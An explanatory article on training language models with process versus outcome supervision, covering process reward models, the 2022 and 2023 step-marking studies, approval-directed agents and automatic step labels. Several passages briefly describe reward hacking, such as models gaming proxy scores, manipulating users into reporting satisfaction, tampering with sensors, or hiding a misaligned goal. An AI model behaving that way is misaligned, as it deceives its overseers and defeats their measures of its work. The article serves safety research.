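# Training AI on how a task is done rather than on its result

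## What it means to train on the process

Many AI systems learn from feedback on their own attempts. The system tries a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The designers have to choose what to score. Outcome supervision bases the feedback only on the final result, such as the answer to a sum, the outcome of a game, or whether software passes its tests. Process supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps, whatever the final result.

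The choice between training on the process and training on the result became a practical one for language models once they began to write out their reasoning before answering, because a grader can mark each written step. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. The same choice arises for systems that take a series of actions, such as a program that operates a computer or drives a car. In both cases, designers have to decide how much they care about process-faithfulness, which is how closely a system's steps match the process they wanted it to follow.

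### One sum, two rewards

A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions, or of written reasoning steps, from the start of a task to its end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write it as τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ, aₙ), where each s is a situation and each a is the action that follows. A policy is the rule that picks the next action given what has happened so far. When a language model solves a maths problem, the model is the policy, the situation is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step.

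The two kinds of supervision attach different numbers to the same trajectory:

- Outcome supervision gives one number, R, for the finished trajectory.
- Process supervision gives a number rₜ for every step t, and the total is r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

In the simplest case, R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and each rₜ is 1 or 0 depending on whether step t is right.

Suppose a model has to multiply 12 by 15 and writes three steps: 12 × 10 = 120, then 12 × 5 = 50, then 120 + 50 = 180. The answer is right, but 12 × 5 is 60 and 120 + 50 is 170, so the last two steps are each off by ten and the errors cancel out.

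| Step | Is it true? | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 10 = 120 | Yes | No feedback | r₁ = 1 |
| 12 × 5 = 50 | No, it is 60 | No feedback | r₂ = 0 |
| 120 + 50 = 180 | No, it is 170 | No feedback | r₃ = 0 |
| Whole solution | Right answer | R = 1 | Total of 1 out of 3 |

A program that only compares the final answer, 180, with the answer key gives the solution full marks despite its false steps. Training on that reward makes every step more likely, including the false ones, because the same reward applies to the whole solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "trace error" for a wrong step in a solution with a right answer. It counts these errors separately because a designer can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but that filter misses wrong steps that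 lead to a right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) also identifies these false positives as the main weakness of checking final answers.

Process supervision needs a definition of a correct step, and the definitions in use give different results for this sum. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small language models, sets the process reward to the share of steps that match the expected intermediate calculation. Checked as equations, the three steps score 1/3. A cruder program that checked only the number after each equals sign would give them 2/3, because the last line has the expected 180. Uesato and colleagues had people find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. They counted that step and every later one as incorrect. Under this rule,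 a true but useless line, such as 12 × 3 = 36, is not a mistake.

Designers can also combine the two rewards, and the weights determine which faults lower the score most. For example, the solution 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 5 = 60, 120 + 60 = 190 has two correct steps and a wrong answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* tests three mixtures. With 90% of the weight on process, this solution scores 0.6 and the lucky solution scores 0.4. With equal weights, this solution scores 0.33 and the lucky one 0.67. With 90% on outcome, this solution scores 0.07 and the lucky one 0.93. The solution with the wrong answer scores higher only when process has more than 75% of the weight.

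In practice, the step scores usually come from a reward model, a model trained to predict judgements of quality. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, while an outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether the final result was right. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between checking answers with a program and scoring steps with a PRM. A trustworthy checking program is hard to fool, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A PRM gives feedback at every step, but it is a learned approximation, so it can be biased and is open to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores in ways the designers would reject if they understood them.

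Jia and colleagues proved that, in a precise statistical sense, step rewards make learning only somewhat easier than total rewards do, even though they show where a solution went wrong. Their method takes trajectories labeled only with a total reward, fits a step-reward function whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, and passes the fitted rewards to any algorithm that requires step rewards. As long as the data cover the situations and actions that arise under the policy being evaluated, the resulting error in evaluating it grows at most with the length of the trajectory to the power 3/2, and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories.

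However, the theorem assumes that R is the true sum of the step rewards. If the designer cares whether each line of the working is correct, the true total for the 12 × 15 solution is 1 out of 3, but the answer key gives it a perfect score. More scores from the answer key will not reveal the error. The result helps anyone who wants right answers from less detailed feedback, but it does not reduce the trace error.

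### Three meanings of "the right process"

Researchers use "training on the process" to mean training on steps that are valid, steps that an overseer approves, or steps that resemble what people do. The overseer is the person, or the model acting for a person, who judges the system's behaviour. In easy arithmetic, the same steps usually meet all three descriptions, which may be why the three meanings are so often treated as one.

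A step can be valid, approved by an overseer, or typical of how people work without being all three. Take 12 × 15. Since 12 is 13.5 − 1.5 and 15 is 13.5 + 1.5, the product is 13.5² − 1.5², or 182.25 − 2.25, which is 180. Every step is valid, but hardly anyone would do it that way. An overseer in a hurry might approve 12 × 5 = 50, though it is wrong. A pupil who already knows the answer is 180 might well write 120 + 50 = 180 to get there, and a model that copied such pupils faithfully would reproduce the mistake.

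Published descriptions often merge two of the meanings. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes a reward for each correct step and then says that the method trains the model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". Correctness and endorsement are the same only if the people marking the steps make no mistakes. Uesato and colleagues count two procedures as process-based: rewarding steps that annotators judged correct, which targets validity, and training a model to reproduce solutions that people wrote, which targets resemblance. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that if a PRM rewards steps that look plausible instead of steps that are valid, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

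The main training methods divide along these lines:

- **Validity** is the target of PRMs trained on steps that people have marked, and of the automatic scores that researchers use to replace the markers.
- **Approval** is the target of methods that reward a step according to the overseer's forecast of where it leads. David Lindner, a researcher who works on one of them, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the ordinary reward mostly evaluates outcomes, so for an intermediate plan it is often zero. A separate approval reward covers whether the step makes sense for the long term.
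- **Resemblance** is the target of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded trajectories. It is also the target of human-anchored optimisation, which improves results while penalising departure from a model of human behaviour, and of many pacing constraints, which limit how fast or at what moments a system acts.

Validity and approval are harder to tell apart in practice than in principle, because a person who marks a step as valid is also approving it. The difference is whether there is a fact the marker could get wrong. A marker can be wrong about 12 × 5 because it has a correct answer, but a step in a business plan may only allow for better and worse judgement.

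### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, before researchers trained models on chains of thought, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building a whole system around approval. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagined a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action that leads to the best outcome. Because Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, Hugh rarely has to give any, so one person can oversee many agents.

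Christiano favoured approval mainly because it is easier to specify than a goal. An overseer who judges outcomes must, in principle, evaluate the entire future that an action brings about, while one who judges the next action only has to recognise whether it is sensible. Mistakes should also do less damage. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent becomes a mediocre assistant, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the problem and keep pursuing that goal.

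This approach limits how well Arthur can perform. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so when playing chess, Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano conceded that such agents have only as much foresight as their users. He also distinguished approval-based agents, which take the action their user would most approve of, from imitation-based agents, which take the action the user would tell them to take.

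Rating actions also requires care about risk, as one of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposed that Hugh judge the action on what Arthur could know beforehand, and give a very bad rating to a crossing that ends in collapse. The overseer therefore still has to consider outcomes when rating steps.

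### The 2022 case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun turned this line of thought into a general argument in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, they break the task into parts that people can understand, and they supervise the reasoning directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun said that almost none of the ideas were new, and they credited Christiano and Jon Uesato with most of the new ones.

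Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of a business adviser is influenced by Christiano's Arthur and Hugh. An outcome-based adviser learns which trades, launches and hires raised returns. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and AI tools help the supervisor examine each decision before anyone acts on it. Stuhlmüller and Byun also require the system to consist of parts with separate, understandable jobs. Their process-based question-answerer has separate networks for writing search queries, picking out relevant extracts and condensing long answers, and each learns its job from human demonstrations or feedback.

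Stuhlmüller and Byun gave three reasons for preferring AI systems trained on process. One is that long tasks lack outcome data. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects, and the same goes for much of public policy. Trying to persuade someone in a short conversation yields a result within minutes. They feared that AI trained on outcomes would therefore become good at persuasion well before it became good at policy. They proposed breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, an approach they call factored cognition. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, a system would clarify the question, search for studies, check each for relevance, design and risk of bias, discard those that fail and synthesise the rest. If no studies were left, it would relax the question and search again. The strength of the argument depends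 on how well a task can be broken down. The steps of a literature review are familiar, but the essay offers no comparable breakdown for the thirty-year forecast.

They also expected systems to game outcome measures. Designers cannot write down everything they want, so they optimise a proxy, which does not fully distinguish things that seem good from things that are good. A weak system can do little to exploit this, but a very capable one might find that the easiest way to get a high score is to tamper with sensors or corrupt an institution. The 12 × 15 solution is a harmless example of a similar problem, since the check rewards it for ending in the right number regardless of the steps used to get there.

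The remaining reason is that understanding a system's parts gives people grounds to trust it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan well, although nobody had watched a telescope like it unfold many times. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted confidence in AI systems to rest on the same kind of understanding. This requires more than labeling each component with its intended role. MuZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but because its designers trained all the components together for reward, that component may not represent the world in a way a person could understand.

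### The first objections

Stuhlmüller and Byun raised the most serious difficulty themselves. A team can start with a meaningful decomposition, then train all the parts together to improve the whole system's score on some metric. This will almost always do better on any single metric, but it erodes the meaning of the parts until nobody can interpret them separately. They conceded that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", echoing the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on how general methods with more computation keep beating built-in human knowledge. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them.

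Ought hoped that process-based systems could protect themselves. If one part of the system proposed a change that would raise the score but make a component's role less clear, another part would evaluate and reject it. A reader commenting on Ought's essay asked why the people maintaining a real system would ever install such a rule when they are under pressure to improve the metric. The reader thought economics was more likely to help, because using one general-purpose vision network with many robot arms is cheaper than training a new system for each arm. Another commenter replied that maintainers have their own reason to be cautious, because a system tuned to one metric on one set of data may misbehave when conditions change. That is a real incentive, but it favours testing under new conditions at least as much as it favours understandable parts.

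Ivan Vendrov questioned whether complex processes are easier to reason about than outcomes. Vendrov expected that knowing what outcome a system was optimised for, and in what environment, would make its behaviour and failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Either can fail on inputs chosen by an adversary, but engineers can probably generate such inputs automatically for the trained system and guard against them. Vendrov concluded that scarce human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. This argument is persuasive for large hand-built systems, which people can read line by line without understanding the whole. It is less persuasive for short chains of reasoning like the multiplication, which a person can check from end to end.

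A year later Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, objected that the word "process" overstates what a supervisor sees. The supervisor can read the written steps, such as the line 12 × 5 = 50, but each step is itself the outcome of a computation inside the model that nobody has read. Christiano had already named a version of this worry as probably the most important open question about approval-directed agents, namely whether anyone could build one without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. Byrnes thought that Stuhlmüller and Byun's answer was to limit how much hidden computation happens between steps. Holden Karnofsky, who also advocated process-based supervision, relied on different protections. He accepted hours of unreadable thinking between steps, provided that the system was cut off from the world while it thought and that training never rewarded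 a step for its real-world consequences.

Some later experiments support the sceptics on practical grounds. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a long search for a useful process reward across three model sizes and two datasets. The researchers split the reasoning into steps in several ways and scored them with a language model as judge, with rules that matched intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty, but none of these approaches worked. Where a plausible signal existed, it was specific to the task, and a signal suited to linear algebra differed substantially from one suited to logical inference. The experiments used problems whose answers a program could check, where outcome supervision is strongest and where Stuhlmüller and Byun had least need of an alternative. The step scores also all came from software rather than from people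 reading each step.

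## Rewarding steps that people have marked

Two earlier studies, from 2022 and 2023, had people mark solutions line by line and trained process reward models on those marks. Newer models have since achieved far better maths results than either study, but researchers still use the methods from both and the data from the 2023 study.

### From marks to a reward model

Building a PRM from human marks takes four stages:

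1. A language model, the generator, writes many solutions to each problem, one step per line.
2. People read each solution from the top and mark every step until they reach the first mistake.
3. Researchers train a second language model, the PRM, to predict the marks from the problem and the steps so far.
4. The PRM scores new solutions. Designers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, or as rewards for training the generator.

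Markers stop at the first mistake because later steps are hard to judge. Suppose a pupil writes 12 × 5 = 50 and then 120 + 50 = 170. The second line adds correctly but uses a wrong number, so people could reasonably mark it right or wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines its labels by the position of the first mistake for this reason. *Let's Verify Step by Step* adds that stopping at the first mistake makes the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but only process supervision shows where.

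The training loss measures how badly the PRM predicted the marks. Let cₜ be 1 if the marker accepted step t and 0 if the marker rejected it. Let pₜ be the PRM's probability that step t is right, given the problem and the steps up to t. Summing over the marked steps, the loss is

L = −Σₜ [cₜ log pₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Each term is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the PRM gave to the person's mark. Suppose the PRM rates three steps as correct with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. If the person accepts the first two and rejects the third, the loss is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.51 = 0.57. If the person accepts all three, the last term is 0.92 and the loss is 0.98. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the total loss over all the marked solutions.

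### One score for a whole solution

To choose between solutions, designers have to turn the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Because the markers stopped at the first mistake, each pₜ estimates the chance that step t is right when the steps before it are right. The product of these chances therefore estimates the probability that every step is right, even if the steps aren't independent.

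Multiplying the step scores gives 0.38 for a solution with steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, and 0.73 for one with three steps at 0.90. The PRM ranks the second solution higher because the first has a doubtful step alongside its two near-certain ones. Scoring by the weakest step gives the same order, 0.40 against 0.90. The two rules can disagree when solutions differ in length. Ten steps at 0.95 have a lower product than three steps at 0.90 (0.60 against 0.73) but a higher weakest step. The product therefore slightly penalizes long solutions, while the weakest-step rule doesn't account for small risks adding up.

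The choice between multiplying the step scores and taking the lowest one has made little difference in practice. Lightman and colleagues' best PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a PRM on the same human marks and tried both rules on solutions from two generators. The lowest score did slightly better with the smaller generator (65.6% against 64.9%), and the product did slightly better with the larger one (69.4% against 69.2%).

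When the scores are used as training rewards, a designer can add their logarithms instead of multiplying the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward for step t as rₜ = log pₜ, so the total reward is the logarithm of the product. The three steps in the first example get rewards of −0.01, −0.05 and −0.92, so the doubtful step accounts for nearly all of the penalty.

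### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of supervising steps and supervising results on a task in ordinary language. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 7,118 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers, and tested it on another 1,319.

One version of the model learned from outcomes. It started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions with right answers, then repeated the cycle. Another version learned from process, by imitating the full solutions that people had written for the dataset. Training the outcome version required only the final answer to each problem, which is at most four tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while training the process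 version required hundreds of tokens per problem.

The researchers also trained reward models of both kinds. The ORM learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The PRM learned to predict whether all the steps so far were correct, so its prediction after the last step covers the whole solution and there is no need to multiply step predictions. For the PRM, people marked 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, giving 9,856 step labels. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test for markers, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those for disagreeing too often with other markers. Because the set of marks was small, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM, so it had already learned from outcomes before training on the human marks.

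They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and the share of right-answer solutions with a trace error, which human raters judged on 200 solutions per system. The main results were:

| How the model learned | How researchers picked its solution | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
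| By imitation | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| From right answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| By imitation | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| By imitation | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| From ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| By imitation, then from ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| By imitation, then from PRM scores | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

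With a majority vote, the outcome-trained and imitating models got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

The size of the trace-error gap is uncertain. The low end of each range counts only the errors that both raters marked, the high end counts errors that either rater marked, and the ranges for the first two rows overlap heavily. Human marks were least consistent on trace errors. When raters judged whether a right-answer solution was sound throughout, they agreed 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. For finding the first mistake in the training solutions, kappa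 was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains an obvious mistake, whereas a wrong step on the way to a right answer can be subtle.

The researchers also let the imitating model decline the 30% of questions on which the PRM was least confident. This cut its final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The outcome-trained model's error fell only threefold when it could decline the same share. The researchers suggested that a reward model can judge its own confidence better when it can rely on the steps.

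### The outcome model that learned to check steps

The ORM was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the ORM learned to check the steps because recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer itself.

This helps to explain the other results in the table. Picking solutions with the ORM cut the imitating model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% achieved with the PRM. Training a model on ORM scores instead of directly on right answers cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels. The researchers also trained a model on PRM scores. At each step, the model proposed 96 options, the researchers kept the one the PRM scored highest, and the model learned from the finished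 solutions. It did no better than the model trained on ORM scores, so on these problems human marks added little once a good ORM was available.

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. Wrong steps in grade-school arithmetic rarely lead to right answers, so checking the steps helps a model predict whether an answer is right. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

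Later results on harder mathematics suggest that the effect is real but partial. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The F1 score, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. A large ORM scored 38.9, which was higher than several published PRMs but well below the 56.5 scored by a much smaller PRM trained on human marks. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the effect to train a reward model that writes a verdict on every step but is rewarded only for judging the final outcome correctly.

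### PRM800K

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, built on GPT-4, and MATH, a much harder set of competition-style problems. Their training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had.

Markers labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and reasonable and makes progress towards the answer. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. The true but useless line 12 × 3 = 36, which passed under Uesato and colleagues' rule, would be neutral at best. The researchers could decide later how to treat neutral steps, and they counted them as positive. Markers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer.

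The researchers chose solutions for marking that their current PRM scored highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so marking them teaches it more than marking obviously wrong ones. The researchers collected most of the marks in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds.

As a result, only about 14% of the marked solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the marked steps were correct. The set must therefore contain few trace errors, but a PRM trained on it still learned to catch some. On the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, Zhang and colleagues' version found the mistake 38% of the time. The next best PRM they tested, excluding their own new models, found it 28% of the time.

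### What the 78.2% measured

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that the researchers had kept out of training. The PRM scored the solutions, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one, which was right for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM clearly beat both, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the ORM did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because it gave high scores to some wrong ones, while the PRM's accuracy stayed about the same.

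The PRM made mistakes too. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up the same. The generator counted five ways to swap matching colours and answered 1/6, and the PRM accepted the faulty step. The correct answer is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour Alice moved.

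Lightman and colleagues deliberately left training the generator by reinforcement learning for later work, so the 78.2% measures how well a PRM chooses among solutions from a fixed model. The study did not test what a model would learn from step rewards, or whether it would exploit them. The program checked only final answers, so the study contains no measurement of trace error like the one from 2022.

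Safer methods sometimes make a system less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI described process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, because it improved results while rewarding reasoning that people endorse. The evidence for better results is good, but OpenAI inferred the safety benefit from the design of the reward, since the experiment never trained a generator on that reward.

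### The controlled comparison

The main test did not compare the two kinds of supervision fairly. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's, shared no solutions with it and, unlike the PRM's, was not weighted towards convincing wrong answers. Repeating the experiment with matched human marks would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of the human markers and trained much smaller reward models on its judgements.

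They gave three groups of small models identical solutions and changed only the feedback:

- The first group learned from the large PRM's label for each step, up to the first mistake.
- The second group learned only whether the large PRM had accepted every step.
- The third group learned only whether the final answer matched the answer key.

The first group did best at every size of training set. The second did better than the third because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The first and second groups were both trained on the large PRM's labels, so the first group's advantage over the second came from information about where each solution went wrong. Those labels included the large PRM's errors, so the experiment shows the value of locating mistakes more directly than it shows the value of human judgement.

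The researchers used the same arrangement to test their way of choosing solutions. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong answers it rated most convincing and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest. By comparing the slopes of the learning curves, they estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. The model trained on the largest of these sets performed slightly below the trend. They also tried retraining the selecting model along the way, as they had while collecting PRM800K, but this was unstable and brought no gain.

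They also tested the large reward models on 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, published too late to be in the model's original training data. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the PRM picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. Its lead over the ORM was 18 percentage points in calculus, 11 in chemistry, 9 in physics and 4 on the competition questions. The PRM's advantage therefore extended to science problems, although these still have short answers that a program can check.

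### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues found that process supervision made little difference to final answers, while Lightman and colleagues found that it made a large one. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the amount of marking. In their controlled experiment, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only when the two had equal amounts of data. The 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues compared unequal amounts. Its PRM learned from 1,560 marked solutions, and its ORM from as many as 680,000, with 96 for each training problem. Starting the PRM from the ORM probably narrowed the difference in results further.

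The difficulty of the problems also matters. A label of "wrong" is informative when most solutions to a problem are right, but it adds little on a hard problem, where nearly every solution contains a mistake somewhere. The reward model then has to infer where the reasoning failed, unless a step label marks the location. The stronger base model seems less important, since small models also benefited in the controlled comparison.

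Zhang and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Their PRM trained on PRM800K was not good at picking correct answers from a newer generator's solutions. With eight solutions to choose from, it averaged 64.9% over seven sets of problems, below the 66.2% of a simple majority vote. With 64 solutions, it was slightly behind the vote even on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used. Yet it was better at finding mistakes than PRMs trained the same way on machine-made labels, scoring 56.5 on ProcessBench while they scored 28.9 to 46.5.

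Part of the reason is that a test of final answers doesn't reward a PRM for noticing bad steps. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand and found wrong steps in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems. A PRM that marks these solutions down, as it should, can lose points. The marks in PRM800K also describe the mistakes of one GPT-4 model in 2023, and a newer generator may make different ones. Lightman and colleagues' result is good evidence that human step labels can improve answers, but the gain depends on the generator and the test. The evidence that these labels help a model find mistakes is more consistent.

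### Mathematics and human marks in 2026

The mathematics in both studies is now easy for leading models, and most of the progress came from outcome supervision. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how rewarding correct final answers took models from poor to near-perfect results within a year on contests with numerical answers. It adds that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs. Uesato and colleagues saw the same gap between correct answers and sound reasoning in grade-school arithmetic. By 2026, AI systems were working on research-level mathematics, where there is often no answer key and the proof itself is the result.

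Shao and colleagues' own system shows how the role of human marks has changed. Mathematicians scored whole proofs 1, 0.5 or 0 for rigour, and the researchers trained a verifier model to predict those scores. This created a new version of the trace error, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that weren't there. The mathematicians therefore also marked the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained another model to check them. They then used the verifier's scores to train the model that wrote the proofs. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

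PRM800K is still in use. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) treats it as a standard training set, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, take their hardest training examples from it. They also question judging each step only by what came before. Current models often try an idea and backtrack when it fails, and a PRM that isn't given the later steps may mark a useful detour as the first error. In their tests, giving the PRM the rest of the solution cut the share of cases in which it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%.

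People now mark steps outside mathematics too, with mixed reliability. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of 2,264 actions by computer-operating agents served the user's task, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.84). Broader judgements of quality are harder to make reliably. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic verifiers agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome, and attributes this to process being more subjective to judge.

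Researchers increasingly use new human marks to test verifiers, because expert marking has become so slow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. The work took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step. A leading PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 when it had to find the first error in these solutions, and the weaker verifiers accepted almost every step. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central challenge for PRMs as getting reliable step labels without people marking everything.

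## Producing step rewards without human markers

Marking hard solutions by hand is slow, so researchers commonly get step rewards from software. The four main sources differ in what designers must supply and in what the reward measures.

| Source of the reward | What goes in | What comes out for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Problems with known answers, and a model that can finish partial solutions | The share of continuations that reach the right answer |
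| Inference from outcomes | Finished solutions labelled right or wrong | A score, fitted so that the scores together predict the outcome |
| A model judge | A problem, a solution and instructions for judging it | A verdict, often with written reasons |
| A checking program | Claims in a fixed format, and a source of truth for each kind of claim | A mark for every claim the program can check |

### Finishing the solution many times

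A rollout is a continuation sampled from a given point of a trajectory to see how it ends. In Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, a language model takes a problem and the first t steps of a solution, then writes the rest several times over. A program compares each final answer with the answer key. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the estimate as

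cₜ = (continuations from step t that reach the right answer) ÷ (all continuations from step t)

If the model writes eight continuations from a step and six of them succeed, the step scores 0.75. Designers can train a PRM on this fraction, called a soft label. Math-Shepherd uses a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

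Eight continuations give a rough estimate. If a correct step leads to the right answer only 20% of the time, all eight continuations will fail about 17% of the time, and the hard label will then mark the step wrong.

Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Testing every step of a 16-step solution with eight continuations each takes 128 continuations. To find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer, Luo and colleagues' algorithm, OmegaPRM, starts in the middle. If any continuation from step 8 succeeds, it treats the first eight steps as sound and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It finds the error in four rounds, or 32 continuations. The algorithm also keeps the continuations and searches those for errors too, favouring wrong answers that branch off from points where the model usually succeeds. With the same amount of computation, it produced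 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 for the step-by-step method.

Luo and colleagues report that their PRM helped raise a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that rise came from taking a plain majority vote over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes by PRM score added the other 2.2 percentage points. Weighting them instead with a PRM trained on the human marks in PRM800K added 0.4 points, but those marks describe a different model's mistakes.

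### A wrong step with a good score

Suppose a model working on 12 × 15 writes 12 × 10 = 120 and then 12 × 5 = 50. Of eight continuations from that point, six change 50 to 60 and finish at 180, and the other two finish at 170. The false line scores 0.75, the same as a true line with six successful continuations out of eight. It also gets a hard label of correct, and OmegaPRM's search would look for the error later in the solution.

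Conversely, a valid first step towards a difficult result scores 0 if the model finishing the solution isn't good enough to get there. The score depends on that model as well as on the step, so the same false step gets a higher score as models get better at repairing mistakes.

A rollout label therefore measures the prospects of success from a given point. Training on it is outcome supervision spread over the steps. The arithmetic is clearest when designers reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success, a quantity called the advantage. Take a problem that the model solves half the time:

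| Point in the solution | Chance of success | Reward for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.50 | None |
| After a sound step | 0.75 | +0.25 |
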